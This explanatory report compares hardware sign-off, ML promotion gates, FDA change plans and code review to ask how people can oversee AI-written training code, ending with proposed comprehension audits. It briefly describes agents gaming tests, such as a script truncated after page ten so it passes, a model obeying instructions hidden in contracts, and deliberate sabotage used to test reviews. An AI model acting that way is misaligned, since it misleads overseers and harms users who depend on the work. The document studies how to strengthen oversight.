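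How often wrong designs pass tests depends heavily on the benchmark. Li, Mandell and Pan (2026), in *Formally-Verifiable and Human-Interpretable RTL Generation with LLM-Guided Stepwise Refinement*, cite a study in which 44.2% of AI-written designs that passed all of one benchmark's tests failed formal verification. They add that a new design often has no reference to compare it with. Their system therefore translates the English requirements into a formal contract, and the AI builds the circuit from that contract in small steps. A program must prove each step correct. A reviewer can trace every line of RTL to a decision and a requirement. No proof covers the translation from English, so a misunderstood requirement still reaches the finished circuit.

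AI agents now write the checks as well as the circuits. *LLM for EDA in Front-End Design* (2026) reports that earlier AI systems for writing test programs succeeded on 52% to 72% of tasks. In *BEHAVE* (2026), an agent develops both the circuit and the reference model used to check it. If the agent misread "PIN or fingerprint" as "PIN and fingerprint", it could make the same mistake in both, and comparing them would not reveal it. BEHAVE's developers could find such mistakes in their experiments because they had prepared 600 specifications with matching reference behavior, which people reviewed. A company designing a new product would not start with reviewed reference behavior.

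Sanchez Villalobos and colleagues kept the checker more separate from the design. They gave a language model the specification and a record of the circuit's signals during tests it had passed, but not the RTL, so the model could not mistake the designer's choices for requirements. It detected the effects of 55 of the 68 hidden bugs. A second model wrote assertions about the suspicious behavior, and a formal tool confirmed 41 of the bugs by showing that an assertion failed on the altered circuit and held on the original. Engineers working on a real product have no correct original, so they would have to determine whether a failed assertion came from a bug or was itself wrong.

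Property checking has the same difficulty when the AI repairs the circuit. *Open-Source LLM-Driven Formal Verification* (2026) counted a repair as successful only if the tool proved every property and each property's conditions could occur. The AI succeeded in all five attempts on an arithmetic unit. It failed all five on a counter because some properties' conditions could never occur. It also failed all five on a circuit that shares a resource between users, because the specification was ambiguous.

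The twelve AI models that reviewed circuit designs in *RTLReviewBench* (2026) rarely missed bugs but often rejected correct code, which would give engineers many false alarms to investigate. Half of the bugs that the models appeared to miss were errors in the benchmark. They came from six of its 120 pairs of designs, in which the supposed bug was caused by the way the simulator handled timing or startup.

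In some of these projects, people make the higher-level decisions. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), a person set the goals, suggested directions, approved work and decided when to stop, while agents did the detailed design and verification. This is close to what Drexler calls guidance. The person could rely on measurements from a physical board as well as the agents' reports.

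### What carries over to trained models

Engineers can approve a chip's circuits without reading them because they have a reference design, independent checkers and a strong financial reason to find mistakes before manufacture. People checking a trained model have some of these advantages, but to a much lesser degree.

The reference design is the hardest to replace. Synthesis has to preserve the meaning of the RTL, so a checker can compare the resulting circuit with the RTL. Training has no equivalent requirement, because the training code and data for a translation model do not determine the right German for every English contract, and developers have no earlier version that is correct on all of them. A finished chip can even be turned back into a readable description. In *HWRE-Bench* (2026), an agent recovered working RTL from the layout of an AI accelerator in under ten minutes. Nobody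 can yet recover a comparable description from the parameters of a large model.

When developers compress a finished model or make its code run faster, they can use the original as a reference. The outputs usually differ slightly, as they did for Verkor's accelerator, and someone has to decide which differences matter. Formal methods can also prove some narrow properties of neural networks, mostly for small networks. Neither kind of check shows that the original model behaves as its developers intended.

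Independent checkers are easier to get for AI systems than for chips, since an AI developer can use scripts, outside testers or other models. But when an equivalence checker finds an error in a circuit, it returns an input that anyone can try, and some solvers can also write out a proof for another program to check. When one language model approves another's work, its output is usually only a judgment, without a test input or proof that others can check.

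Chip companies also have a stronger financial incentive to test before release. A chip company pays for masks after sign-off, so another month of checking may save it tens of millions of dollars. An AI company has already paid for training by the time it can test the finished model, so further testing cannot recover that money, and each extra week delays revenue. An AI developer can also withdraw or retrain a faulty model more easily than a chip company can recall a processor, which tempts it to release first and fix problems later.

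Chipmakers can also catch faults that their checks missed. Most first versions of a chip need changes, but engineers usually find the faults in the laboratory before customers receive the product. Internal deployment can similarly expose an AI model's faults, but by then the model may already be affecting its successor. A faulty chip in the laboratory cannot affect the next design unless an engineer copies the fault.

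## Approval gates in machine-learning deployment

A company that retrains a model every day has to decide each day whether the new version should replace the old one, whereas a chip company approves a design once and then manufactures it for years. The company retraining the model usually handles most of these decisions with a promotion gate, a point in the pipeline where a model can proceed only if it passes set checks or a person approves it. Companies built such gates before AI agents existed, first for narrow models such as product recommenders.

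### Google's TFX platform

*TFX* (Baylor, Breck and colleagues, 2017) describes a platform that Google built to train, check and release models with little manual work. One of its first users was the Google Play app store, which recommends apps from a catalogue of more than a million. Thousands of new apps arrived each day, so Google trained new ranking models daily on hundreds of billions of examples.

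The first checks concern the data. Engineers maintain a schema, a short description of what the training data should look like. For example, it might require every record to have an app category from a fixed list. A program compares new data with the schema, reports any differences and suggests a correction. If it finds an unknown category, the store may have added one, and the engineer can accept a change to the schema. If a number field contains text, something has probably broken, and the engineer can stop training on that field until someone fixes it.

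Data checks are necessary because bad data can produce a model that passes every later test. Suppose a model is meant to predict whether a user will install an app, but its training records accidentally include a field showing whether the user did. The model learns to copy that field, so it does very well on test records, which also contain it, and badly in the app store, where that information isn't available yet. Google Play found a related fault when it compared its training data with the live service's logs from the same day. A few fields were always present in the training data but always missing from the logs. In a live experiment, correcting this raised app installs from the store's main page by 2%.

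TFX then tests the model itself. A trial run checks that the model loads, can handle malformed requests and does not use too much memory or processing time. Another check compares the quality of its predictions with a fixed threshold and with the model now in service. If the candidate fails any check, TFX keeps it out of service and alerts the team. In the open-source version, a candidate that passes receives a mark called a "blessing". The release program checks for this mark before it copies the model to the servers, and no person has to look at the model.

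The fixed threshold can stop a gradual decline that the comparison with the current model can miss. Suppose the gate accepts a candidate that is up to a tenth of a percentage point less accurate than the current model, because differences that small are often noise. After thirty such releases, the service could be three percentage points less accurate, though every candidate passed the comparison. Comparing candidates with a much older model would also stop the decline.

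A model can also improve on average while getting worse for a small group. TFX therefore lets teams measure quality separately on slices of the data, such as users in one country. The translation company from the earlier examples might choose scanned contracts as a slice, but only if someone there suspects scans could be a problem.

The thresholds are hard to set because the data change every day and some change in the model's behavior is normal. With tight thresholds, users got tired of alerts and eventually ignored them. Baylor and colleagues found that loose thresholds caught most of the bugs they knew about, since most of those bugs made quality drop dramatically. They acknowledged a strong selection bias in this finding, because they may never have noticed subtler bugs.

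### Trying a model on live requests

Tests on stored data cannot show how people will react to a new model, so companies also try candidates on live requests. In shadow running, the service sends each request to both the current model and the candidate but shows users only the current model's answer. The company can compare the two answers without putting users at risk, but it pays for the computing twice and still does not learn how users would have responded to the candidate. Agents are harder to run this way because they take actions. For example, a shadow copy of an agent that books flights needs a simulated airline, which may not behave like a real one.

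In a limited release, also called a canary release, the company gives the candidate to a small share of users and increases the share in steps if the results are good. If the results are bad, it rolls back, returning everyone to the earlier model. A rollback can take seconds if the earlier model is still running, but it does not undo what the candidate has already done. A customer may have signed a mistranslated contract, and the pipeline may have added the mistranslation to the next day's training data.

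To roll back a model, staff need to know which version was running before and have everything required to run it again. Many companies keep this information in a model registry, a database that lists each version with its files, test results and status, such as "candidate" or "in production". Changing the status can start or reverse a release automatically. The registry also shows who approved a version, and companies can sign its entries cryptographically to make tampering detectable.

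### How large a limited release has to be

Suppose the translation service makes a detectable error, such as changing a number, in 1.0% of documents. The company wants to notice if a candidate raises this rate to 1.2%. Testers usually accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and they ask for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size. With *p*₁ for the current error rate and *p*₂ for the higher one, the number of documents each model needs is

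*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With *p*₁ = 0.010 and *p*₂ = 0.012, *n* is about 42,700. The current model would then make about 427 errors and the worse candidate about 512. The gap of 85 is 2.8 times its standard deviation of about 30, so the test will usually detect it. Detecting a rise half as large, to 1.1%, would take about 163,000 documents for each model.

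If the service handles 200,000 documents a day and sends 5% of them to the candidate, it needs more than four days to collect 42,700. Comparing the candidate with all the remaining traffic, rather than an equal share, reduces the number the candidate must process to about 24,000, which takes two and a half days. The pipeline produces the next model in one day, so the company has to expose more users to each candidate or release models less often. Even with a full sample, one in five candidates with an error rate of 1.2% will pass.

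Rare harm is much harder to detect. If the candidate makes a disastrous mistake in one of every 100,000 documents, there is about a 65% chance that a sample of 42,700 will contain none. Delayed harm may not appear at all. For example, a badly translated termination clause might matter only when the contract ends two years later. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), an international statement of research priorities, recommends studying AI's effects on mental health through cautious, gradual releases modeled on clinical trials. Such effects may take far longer to appear than a daily pipeline allows.

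The calculation also assumes that someone or something recognizes each error. A script can find changed numbers, but a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning may go unnoticed, and people would not have time to read both samples. The formula also treats documents as independent, but 5,000 similar contracts from one law firm provide less information than 5,000 from different customers.

### What the approver sees

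Google's teams evaluated a model on stored data and then in a live experiment before launching it. After launch, the automatic gate handled updates, and people received an alert only when a check failed. Other companies ask a person to approve each release. That person typically sees a page of results with the old and new scores, the scores for each slice of the data and the error rates from the limited release. The page does not show problems that nobody wrote a test for. AI systems may also have produced some of the results. Bengio and colleagues report that frontier developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI internally, including in safety evaluations, so people may struggle to verify the oversight.

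Approval can become routine when the earlier checks work well. If one candidate reaches the approver each day and only one in 200 has a serious fault, the approver will often go months without a good reason to refuse, and may stop reading the results closely. Google saw a similar problem with its data checks, which users tended to switch off if the alerts were often wrong or hard to understand, though one company's experience with alerts is only indirect evidence about approvals. A company can test its approvers by occasionally submitting a candidate with a known fault and recording whether they stop it.

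When an engineer approves a suggested change to the schema without investigating, TFX can treat an error as normal from then on.

Teams may also not want a gate. When Google first built model validation, no product team asked for it, and few switched it on after hearing what it did. Validation used more computing power, did nothing to improve their models and could leave them running an old one. Teams became eager to use it after a failure that it would have prevented, and Google planned to turn it on by default.

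### Change plans for medical devices

United States law requires an approval gate for some changes to medical devices. Manufacturers generally need new authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. For a device that learns from new data, this could mean a new application each time the manufacturer retrains the model. A 2022 law provides an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The FDA reviews the manufacturer's planned changes and their test protocol together with the device, and later updates that follow the plan need no new application.

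FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that a plan contain three parts, which the 2025 edition keeps. The first lists each planned change and the performance it should achieve. The second, the modification protocol, explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of each change separately and of all the changes together.

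The protocol sets pass marks in advance and keeps the test data separate from the training data. The manufacturer compares each update with both the original device and the latest version to guard against the gradual decline described earlier. If an update misses its pass mark and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, the manufacturer must record it and withhold the update. The FDA also asks whether the manufacturer has a plan for rolling back updates. It will consider updates that install themselves without human review, but suggests that manufacturers limit the extent of these updates.

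The FDA's hypothetical examples show where a plan stops applying:

| Device | Covered by the plan | Needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for unstable patients in intensive care | Retraining that reduces false alarms while sensitivity stays within a set margin | Advertising a newly discovered ability to predict instability before it starts |
| Software that analyzes skin lesions | Use with two more smartphones whose cameras meet the stated requirements | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or by patients themselves |
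| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for a particular group of patients, tested as planned | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard |

In the ventilator example, the FDA had approved the change itself, but the manufacturer could not carry out the agreed test. Selling a device that departs from its plan is generally illegal, and the FDA can seek to seize the device or stop its sale.

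*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) reports an update made under a plan. The updated system, Fibresolve, analyzes chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Version 2 also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. IMVARIA, which makes Fibresolve and employs several of the paper's authors, tested both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Version 1 detected 41.0% of the cases and version 2 detected 44.6%. Among patients without the disease, version 1 correctly identified 86.6% and version 2 88.0%.

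Like TFX, the plan combined fixed thresholds with a comparison to the previous version. Version 2 had to detect more than 30% of cases, correctly identify more than 80% of the other patients and be no more than ten percentage points worse than version 1 on either measure. The 95% confidence interval for the change in detection ran from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 9.1, which rules out a ten-point loss but does not establish an improvement. Using the same 300 patients for both versions makes the comparison fair. However, if IMVARIA tests many later versions on them, it may choose versions that suit those particular patients.

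Few manufacturers use these plans. In *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) found plans for 43 of the 794 AI devices (5.4%) that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher figure for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices (16.7%). The two counts are hard to reconcile, but in both, most devices had no plan. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* that Dabek and colleagues think unidentified barriers are holding manufacturers back.

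Outsiders can learn only part of what the plans contain. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* examined the public summaries for 34 radiology devices with plans. The summaries did not mention continuous performance monitoring or how much the data would have to change before the manufacturer retrained the model, though the confidential plans may cover both.

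The EU's AI Act has a similar exception. A provider does not need a new assessment for changes it already defined at the first one. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the law does not specify how detailed that definition must be.

### Bank guidance on model risk

US bank regulators give advice on checking models but do not approve individual models or plans to change them. In April 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced guidance from 2011. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) covers how banks should develop, test, validate and monitor models, and who should be responsible for them. The regulators expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the regulators will not criticize a bank for departing from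 it.

The new guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". A footnote quoted in Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands* leaves each bank's risk management to decide on controls for excluded tools. The regulators plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including both excluded kinds. For now, if an agent builds a statistical model that predicts whether borrowers will repay, the guidance appears to cover the model but not the agent.

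### Approving a model or approving the process

When people approve every model, their work grows with the number of models. Approving the process once avoids this, but a fault in the process then affects every model it produces. The translation company's number-checking script, for example, would miss the same decimal-comma mistake in every new model.

The FDA approves a process only for one device and a short list of changes. The Australian company Harrison.ai petitioned the FDA to trust manufacturers more broadly by exempting several types of radiology software from premarket review under certain conditions and letting manufacturers assess the risks themselves. The FDA refused in April 2026, as Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, and suggested change plans instead. It argued that clearance for one product does not show that a manufacturer can develop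 the next one well. In one product category, the FDA had first put on hold every application that it cleared over several years, in each case partly because of problems with performance testing or results. Many of those manufacturers already had authorization for similar software.

The petition had also argued that radiologists would readily notice if an update made the software worse. The FDA replied that radiologists often do not know the correct diagnosis when they see the software's output. In breast screening, for example, a doctor may need a biopsy to find out whether the software was right.

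A process approval is also hard to maintain when AI agents keep changing the process. If they rewrite the test script, the earlier approval gives little assurance about the next model, just as the ventilator company's plan stopped applying when the company changed the reference standard. A developer can let agents change the training method but allow only people to change the tests, thresholds and release program, much as imec kept its chip-design agents from accepting their own changes.

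Changes to general-purpose models are even harder to plan and approve in advance. The FDA can approve changes to a medical device in advance because the device has a stated use, and a new use normally requires a new application. A new general-purpose model may have abilities that its developers did not plan or test for, so frontier developers still decide separately whether to release each major model.

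## Code review at AI developers

Promotion gates and the scripts that train and test each model are programs. If agents can rewrite these programs, someone has to check what they wrote. Software companies usually do this through code review. A programmer proposes a change, which appears as a list of lines to add and delete, and automatic tests run on it. A second programmer reads the lines, comments on anything wrong or unclear, and approves the change or asks for corrections. After approval, the first programmer merges the change into the shared code.

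Code review finds bugs and means that at least two people know what the code does. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites research in which reviewers named understanding the change as their main difficulty, and other research which found that participation in reviews predicts how many defects appear after release. When an agent writes the code, the reviewer may be the first person to read it.

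### How much there is to read

Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), which covers the amended prospectus for the company's stock-market listing. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) reported the same share in October, after Anthropic published the first version of the prospectus. From July to September, Anthropic's average daily volume of new code per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 average.

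In June, Anthropic had reported much lower figures: more than 80% of merged code in May, and eight times the 2024 output for a typical engineer in the second quarter. Some of the difference may arise because the 80% covered only code merged into production. The company's leaders were already estimating 90% or more when they included scripts and experimental code. An average can also far exceed the typical engineer's output if a few engineers each run many agents.

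Anthropic warns that the eightfold rise in lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure only quantity. In a March poll of 130 of its research staff, the median estimate was that AI let them produce about four times as much. For reviewers, however, the number of lines matters more than their value, because they have to read each line to find out whether it is useful. By June, human code review had become "a new bottleneck" at the company. According to Europa Press, Anthropic stated in its prospectus that it does not expect to be able to let Claude build successive frontier models safely without meaningful human supervision or understanding.

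The amount of code contributors submit gives a rough idea of how much reading review involves. In the open-source AI projects that Bodkin and colleagues studied, the median regular contributor submitted about 6,260 lines in the first quarter of 2024 and 17,720 in the second quarter of 2026. With 65 working days in a quarter, that is about 96 and 273 lines a day. Suppose a colleague can read 300 lines an hour carefully, or 600 in a hurry. The last row of the table shows a hypothetical contributor who started at the open-source median and then increased output as much as Anthropic's engineers did.

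| Code per engineer per day | Reading time at 300 lines an hour | Reading time at 600 lines an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 96 lines (early 2024) | 19 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 273 lines (mid-2026) | 55 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 4,330 lines (45 times early 2024) | 14½ hours | 7 hours |

The reviewers are the same engineers whose agents write the code, so on average each has to read as much as one engineer's agents produce. An engineer who spends two hours a day on careful review can read 600 of the 4,330 lines, or about 14%. Reading twice as fast raises this to 28%. Anthropic's engineers may have started from a different level, and some files need little attention, but neither is likely to cut the time needed to review all the lines from 14½ hours to two.

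Remarks from staff suggest that many people at AI companies have stopped trying to read all the code that agents write. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher, who posts under the name roon, wrote that people had still read the code one or one and a half model generations earlier, but now had to ask another copy of the model to read it. Boris Cherny, who created the programming agent Claude Code, said that at Anthropic, automated reviews and limits on agents' inputs serve as the safeguards and people step in only for exceptions. These are individual accounts, and Bodkin and colleagues found no frontier developer that publishes a measure of how well its staff understand what agents write.

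### Review in open-source projects

Open-source projects review their code in public, so outsiders can count the reviews. Bodkin and colleagues collected data on 2,135 code repositories at 224 organizations. Of these repositories, 1,278 belonged to 179 AI developers, and the other 857 were AI projects at 45 larger organizations. The researchers compared the first quarter of 2024, which predates the coding agents they could trace, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026. Merged changes per quarter rose from about 54,000 to 162,000.

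The researchers treated a change as AI-assisted if it carried a trace of an AI tool, such as a "Generated with Claude Code" note, an agent's account as the author, or a label that certain tools attach. By the second quarter of 2026, 17% of submitted changes had such a trace. The researchers put 42 accounts in a separate group because each had merged at least 300 changes in a single quarter, a volume that suggests automation. A change counted as reviewed if a person other than its author had submitted a formal review within eight weeks.

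| Type of change | Reviewed, early 2024 | Reviewed, June 2026 | Comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | Comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No traceable AI use | 77% | 79% | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| Traceable AI use | none found | 71% | none found | 1.4 |
| Bulk accounts | 49% | 20% | 1.8 | 0.8 |

Outside the bulk accounts, people kept reviewing most changes. The review rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about eight percentage points below the rate for other changes, but the table counts every change equally, so a few very busy projects can dominate the result. When Bodkin and colleagues weighted each project by its number of active core contributors, the gap vanished, with rates in June 2026 of 78.1% for changes with traceable AI use and 78.2% for those without. The lower rate therefore seems to come from some high-volume projects rather than from a general habit of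 accepting AI-written code without review.

The bulk accounts made a larger difference. They produced 4.7% of merged changes in early 2024 and 15.2% in the second quarter of 2026. The share of all merged changes that no person had reviewed rose from 24% in early 2024 to 32% in June 2026, based on the monthly counts. Excluding the bulk accounts, it was 23% in both periods. The rise may matter less than it seems, because the researchers did not examine what the accounts submitted, and some of it may have been routine changes, such as version number updates, that hardly need individual review. In the 332 repositories that were active throughout, people still reviewed 44% of bulk changes in June 2026, so much of the fall in human review comes from projects that were new or had been less active.

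Comments per thousand lines declined in every group. By June 2026, they were at 46% of the early 2024 level on changes without traceable AI use and 36% of that level on AI-assisted changes. Both figures cover only changes that a person reviewed.

Larger changes account for much of the decline. The average reviewed change without traceable AI use grew from about 370 lines to 600, while the average number of comments on it fell from about 1.45 to 1.10. AI-assisted changes received about as many comments, 1.11 on average, but were longer, at 770 lines. Outside the bulk accounts, reviewers wrote about twice as many comments in June 2026 as in an average month of early 2024, on nearly five times as much code. Part of this growth comes from the larger number of projects in the later data.

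Reviewers may have left fewer comments per line because they paid less attention, as Bodkin and colleagues suggest, but there are other possible reasons. The line counts include generated files and code copied from other projects, which reviewers may reasonably skip. A reviewer can also read carefully and find nothing to say, or put the criticism in a summary, which the researchers did not count. Automated tools may have removed small faults that people used to point out. On the other hand, the review rates may make oversight look better than it was, since a reviewer can approve a change without reading it.

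The division into AI-assisted and other changes is also unreliable. OpenAI's Codex leaves no trace by default when programmers run it from the command line, and some projects combine the steps of a change in a way that erases any trace. The group without traceable AI use must therefore contain some AI-written code. Regular contributors in that group more than doubled their output, which suggests that many of them also used AI. If so, the true difference in review between AI-written and human-written code could be larger or smaller than measured.

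Reviewers in these projects were also under much less pressure than those at the frontier companies. Regular contributors submitted 2.8 times as much code as in early 2024, compared with the 45-fold increase at Anthropic, and they could still read all of it if each spent an hour a day. The steady review rates in these projects therefore give little reason to expect that rates would hold steady inside a frontier company.

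### Code that passes its tests

Developers who cannot read all the code tend to rely on tests. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers about how they supervise software agents. Most were experienced programmers, and all but one used agents several times a week. They oversaw an agent by configuring it before giving it a task, planning the work with it, watching it as it ran, and reviewing the result. They had difficulty reviewing the code, and one shortcut was to treat passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct.

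Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked at Microsoft, which also employed the researchers, so the interviews cannot establish how common this shortcut is. But the researchers chose heavy users at well-resourced organizations and expect other people to find oversight harder.

Passing tests is a weak guarantee that code works. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite studies of AI-written repairs that passed their tests but did not work, like some of the chip designs in imec's project. An agent can also satisfy a test without doing the job. Suppose someone asks an agent to speed up a script that compares the numbers in a contract with those in its translation. All the test contracts are under ten pages, so the agent makes the script stop after page ten. The script runs faster and passes every test but ignores most of a long contract. A person reading the change would notice the limit at once.

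Code that works may still be unfit to merge because other engineers can't build on it. Anthropic's definition of good code includes being understandable to another engineer. Its staff did not fully agree on how Claude's code compared with human code, but many thought it had been worse in late 2025 and was about equal by mid-2026. A test suite cannot settle that question because tests don't measure how clearly code is written.

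As evidence that Claude's code works, Anthropic reports that its staff correct Claude or take over from it less and less often. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another Claude model judged each session, counting it as a success if Claude had clearly completed the task without needing correction. These figures probably reflect real improvement, but people also make fewer corrections when they stop reading the code. Bodkin and colleagues note that counts of human interventions do not distinguish a developer who understood the code from one who only reacted to its output.

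### AI reviewers

When people cannot read all the code, other AI systems can review it. At Anthropic, a Claude reviewer checks proposed changes for bugs, security flaws and other defects before they are merged. The company tested the reviewer retrospectively and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its public chat service.

Those bugs had got past the company's engineers and its other checks, so catching a third of them is a substantial improvement, but about two thirds would still have gone through. If such bugs were as common per line as in 2024, an engineer who produced 45 times as much code would introduce 45 times as many of them, and 30 times as many as before would remain after AI review. The real rate may be much lower if Claude now writes more careful code, but the calculation shows how far growth in the volume of code can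 outweigh better review.

The test also covered an earlier period when people wrote more of the code, and Anthropic says Claude caught mistakes that the company's engineers had missed. Claude may do worse at reviewing changes it wrote itself, since copies of one model tend to miss the same things. For example, someone might ask an agent to remove duplicate contracts from the translation model's training data. The agent deletes every contract that shares a title with another, and the reviewer, given the same request, considers this reasonable. A person who knows that clients give many different contracts the title "Services Agreement" would stop the change.

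A company can use a different model as the reviewer. It can also withhold the author's explanation, so that the reviewer has to work out what the code does from the code itself. Neither step helps if the request was wrong or left out something important, because both models work from the same request.

False alarms are another problem, and Anthropic gives no figure for them. The AI models that reviewed circuit designs in RTLReviewBench often rejected correct code. If 20 of every 1,000 changes contain a serious bug, a reviewer that catches a third of them finds about seven. If it also raises an alarm on one in twenty of the 980 sound changes, it produces 49 false alarms, and only one alarm in eight is real. Investigating every alarm uses up much of the time the reviewer was supposed to save, but engineers who don't may end up ignoring alerts, as Google's teams did.

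Bodkin and colleagues argue that AI review cannot replace human understanding until someone shows that it is adequate. They contrast this with a research agenda by Lu and colleagues and with the startup Recursive, which both aim for AI research without human inspection and acknowledge that safety remains an open problem. A supporter of AI review could answer that nobody has shown human review to be adequate either, and that Anthropic's own engineers let through all the bugs in its test. This is a better reason to add AI reviewers than to remove human ones, because people and models probably miss different things, and a company that drops either will miss bugs that only that one would have found.

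A company can measure how much each kind of review contributes. Bodkin and colleagues describe two methods that Chan and colleagues proposed. In one, the company instructs an AI system to sabotage the development process, for example by interfering with an experiment, and sees whether its normal checks detect the sabotage. In the other, it traces each known defect back to the change that caused it and records how much human and automated review that change received. The second method uses real defects, but it gives results only after the company has found them.

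### Choosing what people read

When people can read only a seventh of the code, a company could choose the changes they read at random. This helps it estimate how often its agents make mistakes, but is a poor way to stop a particular one. Suppose a team merges 1,000 changes a week, 50 of which have a serious fault, and its engineers read 60. They have about a 95% chance of finding at least one fault and so learning that something is wrong with the way the agents work. But on average they find only three of the 50. If only one of the 1,000 changes is faulty, they have a 6% chance of seeing it.

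Choosing which code to read by its risk does more to prevent serious harm. At the translation company, 3,500 of a day's lines might belong to a page of usage charts and only 40 to the script that determines whether a new model replaces the old one. An engineer can read those 40 lines in under ten minutes. The code that limits agents' access or records their actions deserves the same care, since a fault there weakens every later check. The company can set its repository to block any change to these files without a named person's approval.

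The developer still has to know which code is risky, which is not always obvious. The release script might call a shared function that rounds numbers, and an agent might change that function while tidying up the charts. If the threshold for serious errors is 0.1% and the function now rounds to the nearest whole percent, a model with an error rate of 0.4% is recorded as having none and passes. An engineer who read only the release script would find nothing wrong with it. Automated tools can list everything a critical file depends on, but the list may grow until people again have more code than they can review.

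People can also read the specification and the tests instead of the code. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed did some of this when they planned work with an agent before starting it. Correcting one sentence in a plan takes less time than finding its consequences in thousands of lines of code. The most useful part of the tests to read is the list of inputs and expected results. The accountant who would notice the decimal-comma mistake in a finished contract could also spot it in that list without knowing how to program. The tests then need the same protection as the release script. If agents write thousands of tests, people also have to choose which of them to read.

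For some work, developers can measure the result instead of reading most of the code. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's API by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The drop in errors is strong evidence that the fixes did what Anthropic wanted, but the error count would not reveal a fix that hid an error message or caused another fault elsewhere.

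All these methods depend on the reviewer understanding the selected code, which a record of approval does not show. Bodkin and colleagues therefore propose that independent auditors question the people responsible for a piece of work about what it does.

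## Comprehension audits: testing whether people understand what was built

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, in which the people responsible for a piece of AI research must answer auditors' questions without help from AI. If nobody on the team can explain an important part of the work, the developer pauses it and releases nothing that depends on it until somebody can. No developer has piloted the scheme.

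### How an audit works

An audit covers one "contribution", such as a new dataset, a change to the training method, or a finished experiment and its conclusions. A contribution may contain hundreds of code changes or agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results is responsible for all of it, no matter how much AI did.

The auditors should be outsiders who know the field as well as the developer's own researchers, and nobody may audit work they contributed to or supervised. They learn the company's systems much as new employees do, then stay for months to follow its plans, code, experiments and upcoming releases. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance for outside checks on AI companies, and Bodkin and colleagues think the second would give auditors enough access.

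Auditors can do only a fixed number of audits. They choose some contributions at random to follow trends, and others because the work is important or there are warning signs. For example, a team's output may have tripled while its review comments became rarer, or its agents' logs may show that people seldom question the results. These signs only help auditors decide where to look, and a team that shows none of them may still not understand its work.

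The auditors prepare without telling the team. They read the specifications, code, results and records of decisions, and may use AI to do so, but they must know the work well enough to run the meeting themselves. If the records already show that people engaged with the work, or if the risk is low, the auditors can drop any audit that they didn't select at random and write a short report explaining why. If they go ahead, they notify the team and hold the meeting before anyone has time to study. If the team misses the deadline, its work goes on hold.

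The meeting lasts up to about ninety minutes and resembles a thesis defense. Team members may use software, including AI, to find and display their work, but not to analyze it or produce answers. They must disclose anything they learned after finishing the work, because the audit concerns what they understood at the time. Nobody has to know everything, but each important aspect must have at least one person who can answer questions about it. The table lists the three tiers of required understanding, with questions an auditor might ask the translation company.

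| Required understanding | What it covers | Possible question |
|---|---|---|
| Deep | Design, behavior of the code, and how the team made its decisions | How does your program decide that two contracts are duplicates? |
| Familiarity | Main findings and analysis of results | Why did errors rise on scanned contracts, and what did you do about it? |
| Limited | The model's internals and the root causes of its behavior | No answer required: why does the model obey instructions hidden in some contracts but not in others? |

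Bodkin and colleagues excuse people from explaining a model's internals because nobody in the industry can explain them well. A team that knows how it made a model can therefore pass the audit without knowing what the model has learned. Auditors have to investigate that by examining the model itself.

In one of the paper's two fictional audits, a team has built a program that tries many training settings and automatically promotes the best model for further evaluation. The team lead explains the design well. When asked what happens to a training run that stops early, the lead says the program excludes it. A colleague opens the code and finds that the program fills in missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so it could promote a model from an unfinished run. Nobody in the room knows whether this has happened. The team fails the audit, even though every change had passed its tests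 and a human review.

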